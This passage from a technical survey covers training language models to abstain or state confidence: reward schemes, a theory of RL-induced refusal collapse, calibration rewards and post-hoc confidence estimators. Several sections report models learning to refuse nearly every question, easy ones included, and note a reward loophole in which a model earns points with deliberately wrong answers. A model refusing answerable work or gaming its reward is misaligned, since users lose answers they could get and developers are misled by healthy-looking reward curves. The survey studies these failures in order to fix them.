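| MMLU, new subjects | 48.3% | 67.3% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

The model learned to pick out questions it could answer. On the first set, the original model got 78.5% of the selected questions right, compared with 41.5% of all questions. The last column covers every question, so its figures can't be fairly compared with the accuracy of a model that chose which ones to answer. Over the whole first set, R-Tuning-R gave 38.3% right answers and 5.7% wrong ones, while ordinary fine-tuning gave 66.5% and 33.5%. R-Tuning-R scores higher only if each wrong answer loses more than about one point.

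Part of the loss comes from the labels, which are based on the model's answers before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on this set from 41.5% to 66.5%, so the model could have learned to answer many questions that R-Tuning-R taught it to decline. A single answer is also a noisy test of knowledge, since a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. The method also gives developers no way to set a penalty for wrong answers. If the model is right on 60% of a certain kind of question, about 60% of those examples keep their answers as training targets, and a model that fits them well will usually answer. The implied confidence threshold for answering is therefore about 0.5, no matter how serious an error would be.

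On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as ones about invented animals, a model trained with the main version of R-Tuning refused to answer 87% to 99% of the questions, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Rewarding right answers and penalizing errors

Reinforcement learning scores the responses the model gives at each point in training, so it does not need fixed labels. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the usual point system with λ = 1, for which Chow's threshold is 0.5.

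A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks each final answer against the reference. The model is trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that compares the rewards of a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable.

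In a group of eight with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the average reward is −0.25, and the advantages are about +1.89 for the right answer, +0.38 for each abstention and −1.13 for each wrong answer. If there were instead three right answers and one wrong one, each abstention would have an advantage of −0.38. Training therefore encourages abstention on a question when wrong answers outnumber right ones.

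The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies up to 50 web pages with each question. These are the test results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B, with the web pages included:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
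| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Compared with rewarding only right answers, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. This improves the average score if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.18, with a right answer scoring 1 and an abstention 0. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained on 84.5%, while the models trained only for accuracy were wrong nearly every time.

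The behavior also carried over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%. This R-Tuning baseline differed from the original method because Wei and colleagues labeled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Adding these labels to TruthRL, with a reward of +1 for abstaining on unknown questions, lowered its CRAG score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

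The model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who prefer to select answers after training, report in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained it with different abstention rewards.

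### When a fixed reward leads to constant refusal

The same reward can have a different effect on harder questions. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for an abstention. With 0.5 for an abstention, the advantages are identical to TruthRL's, because GRPO's normalization removes differences in scale and offset. During training on mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B ended up abstaining every time when the abstention reward was 0.5 or more. Qwen3 8B, a much stronger mathematics model, hardly abstained. Before this training, Llama averaged 19% on five sets of test problems and Qwen averaged 75%.

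Zeng and colleagues identify two problems with fixed rewards. The first is that abstentions start to have negative advantages as a model improves, which they call a bias towards overconfidence. By their formula, this happens when the share of answers that are right exceeds the abstention reward. That is Chow's rule on their scale, so it is the intended result for a question on which every answer has the same chance of being right. The second problem is more serious: when right answers are rare, abstentions dominate the training signal, and the model may stop attempting problems before it learns to solve them.

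UCPO changes the reward as training proceeds. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = P_w / (P_u + P_w) × (1 − P_u) − P_r / (P_r + P_w) × P_u

where P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With two right answers, four wrong and two abstentions, γ is about 0.42, so training encourages abstention. With one right, one wrong and six abstentions, it is about −0.34, which pushes the model back towards answering.

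On the mathematics tests, UCPO raised Llama's average accuracy on the questions it answered from 19.1% to 28.5%, with Llama abstaining on 39% of questions. Without the changing reward, abstention rose to about 80%. However, γ depends on how often the model already abstains and includes no penalty for errors. In the group with one right answer and one wrong, any penalty above 1 point for a wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice, but UCPO discourages it.

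### From a rational agent to a gradient learner

An agent that chooses the best action on each question will follow Chow's rule if its rewards are 1, 0 and −λ. But a language model learns through many small updates to weights that all questions share, and these updates are not guaranteed to lead to the same policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions these updates push the model towards refusing every question, including those it can answer.

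In their analysis, the model computes a score v for each question and answers with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

This function saturates: once v is far below zero, P is close to zero and hardly changes as v moves. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The KL term is supposed to keep the model from drifting too far. For a single question, the total push on v is

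P(1 − P) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

where q is the model's chance of being right, (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected score from answering, and v₀ is the original value of v. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both the reward's push and the pull back towards v₀. As P approaches zero, both become very small.

Take λ = 4.5, for which the threshold is 0.82, and a hard question with q = 0.25. Answering it has an expected score of −3.125. With β = 0.01 and v₀ = 2, the two forces are:

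| Score v | Chance of answering | Reward's push | Pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.78 | +0.005 |
| −3 | 0.05 | −0.14 | +0.002 |
| −7 | 0.0009 | −0.003 | +0.00008 |

Without the factor, the pull at v = −7 would be 0.09, far more than the reward's push, and v would already have stopped falling. With the factor, the pull balances the push only when v reaches about −310, where the chance of answering is effectively zero. The KL penalty for refusing everything is also limited. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the KL divergence is about 2.1 nats, which at β = 0.01 subtracts only 0.02 from the model's score.

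Fixed labels do not cause this problem. When the label for a training example is to answer, the cross-entropy push on v is 1 − P, which is strongest when the model almost never answers. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, has to produce an answer before it can get a reward for one.

### Three conditions for collapse

The model ought to refuse the hard question in the example. The harm comes from losing the easy ones as well, and Che and colleagues show that this requires three conditions:

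1. Answering every question would have a negative average score, which means that the average q is below Chow's threshold.
2. All questions share a bounded readout. The score is v = c₀ + c₄φ, where φ is a feature of the question that can only lie between 0 and 1, and the weights c₀ and c₄ are the same for every question.
3. Abstention is a separate action that the model chooses during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the class of models analyzed. For example, if each question had its own adjustable v, the scores would settle at v₀ + [(1 + λ)q − λ]/β. When β is small, these scores give Chow's decision except on questions very close to the threshold.

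Because all questions share the weight c₀, training on hard questions can stop the model from answering easy ones. Suppose 80% of the training questions have q = 0.25 and 20% have q = 0.95. With λ = 4.5, answering is worth −3.125 on the hard questions and +0.725 on the easy ones, for an average of −2.355. The hard questions therefore push c₀ down much more strongly than the easy ones push it up. Once v is low for every question, the factor P(1 − P) also weakens the upward push from the easy questions.

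The model would need a large c₄ to tell the two groups apart, but c₄ grows slowly. The model can recover from the collapse because it eventually shifts its few remaining answers towards questions worth answering. But the recovery time grows exponentially with the size of the weight the model needs, and may be much longer than the training run.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

During the collapse, the average reward rises. In the example with 80% hard questions, it changes like this if the model answers both kinds equally often:

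| Easy questions answered | Hard questions answered | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | −2.07 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.24 |
| 1% | 1% | −0.02 |
| 100% | 0% | +0.15 |

The last row is Chow's rule. The reward improves from −2.07 to −0.02 and levels off, while coverage of the easy questions drops from 88% to 1%. A developer who watches only the reward would miss this drop, but tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right would reveal it.

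A simplified calculation gives the speed of the decline. When v is far below zero, P is about e^v, and so is P(1 − P). If D is the average loss from answering (2.355 in the example), and we ignore the small pull of the KL term and the differences between questions, v falls at a rate of D × e^v. It follows that 1/P grows by D per unit of training time t. Eventually P ≈ 1/(Dt), and the average reward is

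−D × P ≈ −1/t

Che and colleagues prove a more careful version for their shared readout. Until the model begins to recover, the average loss is at most a constant divided by t and at least a constant divided by t × (log t)². The proof also requires several conditions that a developer can check from a run's logs, such as a limit on the KL term's share of the gradient.

Their simulations also used λ = 4.5, with a signal, at three levels of quality, about which questions the model could answer. The best policies would have answered 3.5%, 25.9% and 46.9% of questions. After 10,000 units of training time, the trained policies answered no questions when they had to take the more probable action. Replacing the KL term with a direct penalty on changes to the weights, whose pull does not fade, brought coverage close to the ideal at the two better levels but not at the weakest. Che and colleagues propose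 removing abstention from training and having the model always answer and report its confidence.

### How group normalization changes the penalty

GRPO adds another difficulty, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove the penalty that the developer chose. Consider a group of eight responses with one wrong answer and seven abstentions:

mean = −λ/8

standard deviation = λ√7/8

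advantage of the wrong answer = (−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The penalty λ cancels, so the advantage is the same whether an error costs 1 point or 4.5. A single right answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +√7. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected advantage of answering is

q√7 − (1 − q)√7 = (2q − 1)√7

This is positive whenever q is above 0.5, although with a penalty of 4.5 the threshold should be 0.82. At q = 0.7, for example, training pushes the model towards answering even though the expected score for answering is −0.65.

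The penalty cancels completely only when a group contains a single answer, which is typical once the model averages less than about one answer per group. In a group with three right answers, one wrong and four abstentions, the penalty still matters. The abstentions have a negative advantage if λ = 1 and a positive one if λ = 4.5. For a question with q between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore discourages answers when they are common and encourages them when they are rare. In Che and colleagues' analysis of a model with a separate score for each question, the answer rate settles roughly in proportion to one over the group size. The developer would then be setting the abstention rate, perhaps unknowingly, by choosing the number of responses per question.

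If all eight responses are abstentions, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model answers one time in a thousand, this happens in 99.2% of groups. Some developers discard such groups and sample new ones, which makes each training step more informative but requires more responses. This does not prevent the collapse, because the reward's expected effect per response stays the same.

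### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues first tested the estimator results by training only the four readout weights on an unchanged Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The measurements were close to the predictions. For instance, when the group size rose from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the penalty began to cancel changed by a factor of 3.79, against a prediction of about 4. Below that rate, the size of the penalty had no measurable effect.

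They then trained all the model's weights with λ = 4.5 on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. About 80% of the questions were hard for the model (15% to 35% accuracy) and 20% were easy (at least 90%), so average accuracy was well below the threshold. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could measure the exact probability of answering. They did not divide by the group's standard deviation in these runs, so group normalization cannot explain the result.

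In all three runs, the model's median chance of answering 500 easy questions that were not in the training data fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, its accuracy was statistically confirmed to have stayed above the threshold.

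A control run showed that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. The control removed that signal but kept the hard questions' KL term and the same random choices. Its median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was zero and the KL gradient was below 10⁻⁹, while the control's reward gradient had a size of 108.

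A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, even though the original model already abstained on about half of the questions it could answer. The median chance of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and reached 1.0 by the end, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still left many easy questions unanswered. The late recovery agrees with the theory, but one run cannot show how recovery time depends on model size.

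### How far the result extends

The theorem does not fully cover ordinary transformers. In any model, the KL term splits into one part for the choice to answer and other parts for the wording. But the proof of the 1/t law requires separate weights for answers and refusals and a single number that shifts the score of every question, and a standard transformer has neither. The full-model tests show that a transformer can collapse anyway, at least with a two-token choice and a mixture of questions designed to meet the conditions. Refusals in the model's own words and other model families remain untested, and the theory omits common features of large training runs, such as limits on the size of each update.

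TruthRL's success is compatible with these results. Its penalty of 1 already gives a threshold of 0.5, so group normalization cannot lower the threshold. Che and colleagues also suggest that its training questions, which came with retrieved web pages, may have been easy enough that a model could earn a positive score by answering all of them. The untrained Llama model was right slightly more often than it was wrong on CRAG. On mathematics, where the same model got most problems wrong, the equivalent reward in the UCPO experiments led it to refuse constantly. This fits the condition on average accuracy, although Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the shared factor was responsible.

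A grading problem may produce the same outcome. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based grader with simple matching rules, TruthRL's wrong answers fell to 3.6% and its score to −3.6, so it gave almost no right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions. They attribute this to a less reliable training signal. Strict matching rejects some correct answers because of their wording, which lowers the average reward for answering and could make it lower than the reward for always abstaining.

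## Training models to report confidence or decision probabilities

To avoid the collapse into constant refusal, Che and colleagues have the model always give an answer along with the probability that it is right. A separate program then withholds the answer if that probability is below Chow's threshold. Training does not use the penalty λ, so if λ rises from 4 to 9, the operator raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing the model. This works well only if the reported probabilities are accurate, and in the RiskEval tests the models' stated confidence was often inaccurate.

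### Why the Brier score favors the true probability

Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the reported probability. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is

score = 1 − (Y − c)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when c = p, and any other report lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from the true probability.

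For example, suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 0.7 has an expected score of 0.79, reporting 0.9 has 0.75, and reporting 1 has 0.70. Under a simpler rule, 1 minus the absolute difference between Y and c, the expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4c, which is highest when the model reports 1 instead of 0.7.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

The Brier score alone has a loophole. A model that reports its true probability earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.79 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right. It could earn 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

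reward = Y − (Y − c)²

With a truthful report, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. Damani and colleagues proved that other bounded proper scoring rules also work if the reward for a right answer is large enough. The logarithmic score fails because it is unbounded. If a right answer earns one point, an answer that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 gets 0.

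They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) and applied it to the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and states a number between 0 and 1. They trained it with a version of GRPO that has no KL term and does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining two paragraphs. To vary how much the model could know, the researchers removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science questions:

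| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

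On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. However, the small calibration error makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A model that was right 62% of the time and reported 62% for every answer would have no calibration error, and its average squared error, (Y − c)², would be 0.24. RLCR's was 0.21, so its reports separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. On the other datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21, which is too large for an operator to take a reported 0.8 literally.

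Most of the improvement came from the reward. Simply asking the model trained to answer correctly to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing the analysis, and omitting it cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier had the same calibration error and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR matched that ranking when the model first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model. But this initial training lowered accuracy outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

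The proof describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration rather than a guarantee. One obstacle, proved in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), is that updates that improve accuracy conflict with updates that improve calibration when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. Training can lower such a model's average confidence by making its confident responses less frequent, but those are also the responses most likely to be right.

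Ranking can also get worse while calibration improves. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found this during training with RLCR and two similar methods. The models tried few different confidence values for each question, so training could compare rewards for only a few values. Starting from a model fine-tuned for calibration doubled the number of different values tried and improved both ranking and calibration without reducing accuracy.

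### Why a mandatory report keeps its gradient

The slope of the expected Brier score with respect to the report c is 2(p − c). If a model reports 0 on a question where p is 0.25, the slope is 0.5, which pushes the report back up. When refusing is an action, the corresponding push shrinks as the model becomes less likely to answer. A mandatory report avoids this problem because every response includes a number that is scored against the outcome.

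This reasoning applies directly when the model computes its report as a continuous number. If it writes the number as text, learning again depends on how often it samples different values. Che and colleagues consider this harmless because language models start out overconfident rather than stuck at zero. But the narrow range of values in the previous experiments suggests that a model stuck near the top of the scale could also learn slowly.

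Che and colleagues tested whether reports below the threshold need to be scored precisely, given that the program withholds those answers anyway. When they made the score constant below the threshold, the reports drifted to the threshold and stayed there, and the decisions were never better than with the full score.

They also recommend giving right answers more weight than RLCR does. With a weight of 1 and truthful confidence reports, raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, so a model gains little reward from early progress on hard questions. With a weight of 2, the value they used, the same improvement adds 0.11.

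In the same simulations that had produced constant refusal, the models trained to report confidence answered 3.4%, 24.6% and 44.2% of questions, close to the ideal 3.5%, 25.9% and 46.9%. Che and colleagues then trained language models on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had caused the collapse:

| Model | Coverage of easy questions | Accuracy | Average squared error of the report |
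|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, after (three runs) | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7 billion parameters, after (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

Coverage rose instead of collapsing. The evidence that confidence reports improved is weaker, because squared error falls automatically as accuracy approaches 100%. If the accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, always reporting 69% confidence would have given the smaller model an error of 0.21, and always reporting 94% would have given the larger one an error of 0.06. The researchers used a linear formula to read confidence from the model's hidden state, so the experiments did not test confidence stated in words.

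### Changing the next-token loss

RLCR trains on rewards instead of the next-token loss. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Language Models*, Schmaltz (2025) keeps supervised training but changes the loss. He adds a final layer that estimates whether a whole reply followed the instructions. The estimate depends partly on how closely the reply's hidden state resembles those of labeled examples, so unfamiliar inputs receive low confidence.

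Training alternates between this layer and the language model. In each pass through the data, the layer first learns to classify replies while the language model stays fixed. The language model then trains with the layer fixed. For each reply, let s be the probability that the layer gives to the correct label. The usual cross-entropy loss uses powers of e and natural logarithms, and Schmaltz replaces e with

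β = 2 + s

With two possible tokens and a logit gap of m in favor of the right one, the loss is log(1 + β^(−m)) / log β. At a gap of 1, this is 0.58 when s = 0 and 0.26 when s = 1, while the ordinary loss is 0.31. Replies that are hard for the layer to judge therefore have more influence on training. The training data also include wrong replies, which the model learns to label as wrong but not to write.

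Schmaltz tested the method by having Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, put the last three words of a sentence back in order. The system accepted a reply only if it fell in a region where the final layer estimated an accuracy of at least 95%. On 2,000 Wikipedia sentences, it accepted 55% of replies after training with the ordinary loss and 72% after training with the new one (73% in a second run). The accepted replies were right 97% to 98% of the time. Accuracy over all replies was about the same with either loss, at 92% to 93%, so the benefit was fewer abstentions.

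The system was much more cautious with unfamiliar inputs. When every sentence was 60 words long, it accepted at most 2% of replies, although about 90% of all replies were right. This caution would protect a user from unpredictable errors, but it would also reject nearly all the useful answers.

The model outputs an estimate of the probability that its chosen reply is right, but no value for the second-best reply. This is enough to apply Chow's rule but not to compute the margin between the two replies. The method updates all the model's weights, and the experiments cover only word ordering, so its effect on general ability is unknown.

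### Probabilities for a list of options

*Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) adapts a language model to choose from a given list. The prompt contains a situation, a question and up to 26 options labeled with letters. The model processes the prompt once, without generating text, and the system applies softmax to the logits of those letters alone to get a probability for each option. Because this includes the second-best option, the decision margin is available directly.

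Restricting softmax to the option letters discards the probability the model gave to all other tokens. If A had a probability of 0.03 and B 0.01 over the full vocabulary, the system would report 0.75 and 0.25. The user would not see that the remaining 0.96 was on other tokens, perhaps because neither option fits. A list that may be incomplete therefore needs an explicit option such as "none of these".

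Yan and Guo started from Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They trained small added matrices on 13 million decisions, mostly general and medical, and merged them into the original weights. They used cross-entropy over the options as the training loss and, for the larger models, added a reward based on scoring rules. Finally, they rescaled the probabilities using about 2,000 held-out decisions.

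They tested abstention by ranking 304,822 decisions by the probability of the top option. The paper calls these decisions "hard", which here means that the label names a single correct option rather than a distribution over several:

| Parameters | Accuracy on all decisions | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 83.1% | 92.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 billion | 84.1% | 93.2% | 99.5% |
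| 4 billion | 86.0% | 94.7% | 99.6% |

For the largest model, withholding the least confident 20% of answers removes about 9.8 errors and 10.2 right answers per 100 decisions. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, this improves the score when an error loses more than about 1.04 points.

Calibration varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. The largest model's calibration error was 1 percentage point over all the decisions but 22.6 points on one set of product-catalog questions, where the model was right 64.6% of the time. A single rescaling left the smallest model underconfident on medical decisions and overconfident on general ones, and these errors partly canceled in the overall figure.

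The software also returns a "sharpness" number, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the answer is correct. Sharpness runs from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1, when one option is certain. A two-option question with a top probability of 0.9 has a sharpness of 0.8. If the threshold for answering is a probability of 0.82, an operator who compared sharpness with it would withhold an answer that should go through.

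Yan and Guo also trained the models to mark names and other items in a text. Further training on this task alone reduced the smallest model's decision accuracy from 83% to 71%. Training on both tasks together kept accuracy at 83.5%, but the model was worse at marking items. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of true items found, was 63.1 instead of 73.9. These results cover only choosing and extracting, not how well the models still write or reason at length.

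### Deferral as a learned answer

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that treats deferral as one of its options, giving probabilities for YES, NO and TBD ("to be decided"). An operator can set thresholds on these probabilities without retraining the model. The base model is BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides and does not write replies. The paper therefore demonstrates learned deferral, but it doesn't show how a next-token predictor would respond to the method, and BERT has no general writing ability to preserve.

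The labels come mainly from data on whether one sentence follows from another. YES means the first sentence supports the second, NO means it contradicts the second, and TBD means it does neither. For example, "The manager approved one new project" does not establish that the manager approved all new projects. After training on about 419,000 examples, the model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases.

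The model answered about one in five of the 14,064 cases that called for deferral, 1,729 with YES and 1,143 with NO. The gap between its two highest probabilities averaged 0.54 for the wrong YES answers and 0.41 for the wrong NO answers, so a rule that deferred only when this gap was small would miss many of these errors.

Chandrasekaran compares the model with a version that had to answer YES or NO. The average F1 score over the three classes fell from 0.83 to 0.49, but the comparison is unfair to the forced version, which automatically scored zero on every TBD case. He acknowledges that the study has no separately trained models for comparison.

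The TBD label marks texts that do not settle the question, not texts that the model is likely to misread. If the evidence clearly supports YES, the training label is YES even when the wording is difficult for the model. A system that needs to avoid both answering when the text is inconclusive and misreading a conclusive text still needs a confidence threshold in addition to the learned TBD option.

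### Whether the number reflects the evidence

A proper scoring rule depends only on the reported number and the outcome, not on how the model arrived at the number. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what confidence reports from eight existing models predict. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its own answer and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The answer's token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

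This difference could arise even if confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below a cut-off, confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each confidence rating that the token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses readiness to stand by an answer.

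The test uses token probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence, which works less well for models that reason before answering. In four of the seven comparisons involving those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. A model's internal signals can also contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, even though their internal signals still help separate right answers from wrong ones.

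Kumaran did not test models trained with RLCR, whose reward penalizes reported confidence that tracks commitment to an answer instead of its correctness. RLCR improved ranking, but that does not show that the reported confidence is based on the evidence behind the answer. On HotpotQA, the separate classifier ranked answers almost as well as RLCR did (0.66 versus 0.69) using only the question and the written solution. Both could have relied on visible cues, such as the type of question. On the other question sets, the classifier fell to 0.58 while RLCR stayed at 0.68, which suggests that RLCR learned something more general.

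A model can rely on cues to decide when to abstain as long as new questions resemble the training questions. Otherwise, it may remain confident when the evidence is missing. Reading probabilities from option letters avoids part of the problem, because the same logits determine both the choice and its confidence. Those logits can still depend on irrelevant features, such as the order of the options. Yan and Guo shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions during training to discourage this, but did not measure whether reordering them changes the probabilities.

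## Selecting answers after training with a separate confidence estimate

A system can also withhold doubtful answers without training the model to abstain or to report its confidence. A separate estimator scores how likely each answer is to be right, and the operator sets the threshold for withholding it, as with reported confidence.

Researchers mostly use four kinds of confidence estimator: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the model's own true-or-false classification of the answer, the variation in meaning across repeated answers to the same question, and a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states.

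### Average log-probability

The cheapest estimator uses probabilities that the model has already computed while writing. For an answer of n tokens, the score is

s = (1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

If "George" had a probability of 0.9 and "Washington" 0.8, the score would be about −0.16. Dividing by n keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

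This score measures the probability of one wording, so it drops when the model could express the same answer in several ways, such as "Washington" or "George Washington".

Words around the answer also add noise. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested similar scores on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's replies to TriviaQA questions. Averaging over the whole reply gave an AUROC of 0.60. Averaging over only the tokens that state the answer gave 0.68, and taking the lowest score among those tokens gave 0.75.

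If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of the answer's tokens also depend on that reasoning. The reasoning may already have settled on an answer, so a high probability may just reflect the model repeating it.

### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a method that has the model judge its own answer. A new prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The estimator reads the logits of the two possible verdicts without generating any further text:

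z = logit of "True" − logit of "False"

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

These probabilities are often too high or too low, so Terven and colleagues recalibrate them with logistic regression. They fit two numbers, α and β, on 500 questions with known answers, then replace z with αz + β. For example, if z = 3, the raw probability is 0.95. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, it becomes 0.73. At a threshold of 0.8, the system would show the answer before recalibration and withhold it afterwards.

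Chow's rule applies directly to the logit gap. If a wrong answer loses λ points, the system should answer when αz + β is above log λ, which is about 1.39 for λ = 4. The gap is a margin between two verdicts on the same answer, so it doesn't measure how probable the second-best answer is.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. It generally improved with model size. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on code and multi-step mathematics.

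### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgment.
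3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a group. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples and performs about as well.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. A low entropy counts as high confidence.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, like the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, but the two can rank questions differently. Suppose ten answers to one question split 7, 2 and 1 among three meanings, and ten answers to another split 5 and 5 between two. The entropies are 0.80 and 0.69, so entropy ranks the second question as safer. But the most common answer to the first question has a share of 0.7 and a margin of 0.5 over the runner-up, while the second question has a top share of 0.5 and no margin. Entropy does not measure the decision margin, but an operator can calculate the margin from the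 same groups.

The score also describes the question rather than a particular answer, so the entropy stays the same even if the system shows an answer that only one of the ten samples agrees with. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not detect such consistent errors.

Grouping can also go wrong. A Llama model was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes generated "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these compatible answers in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain.

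### Probes on hidden states

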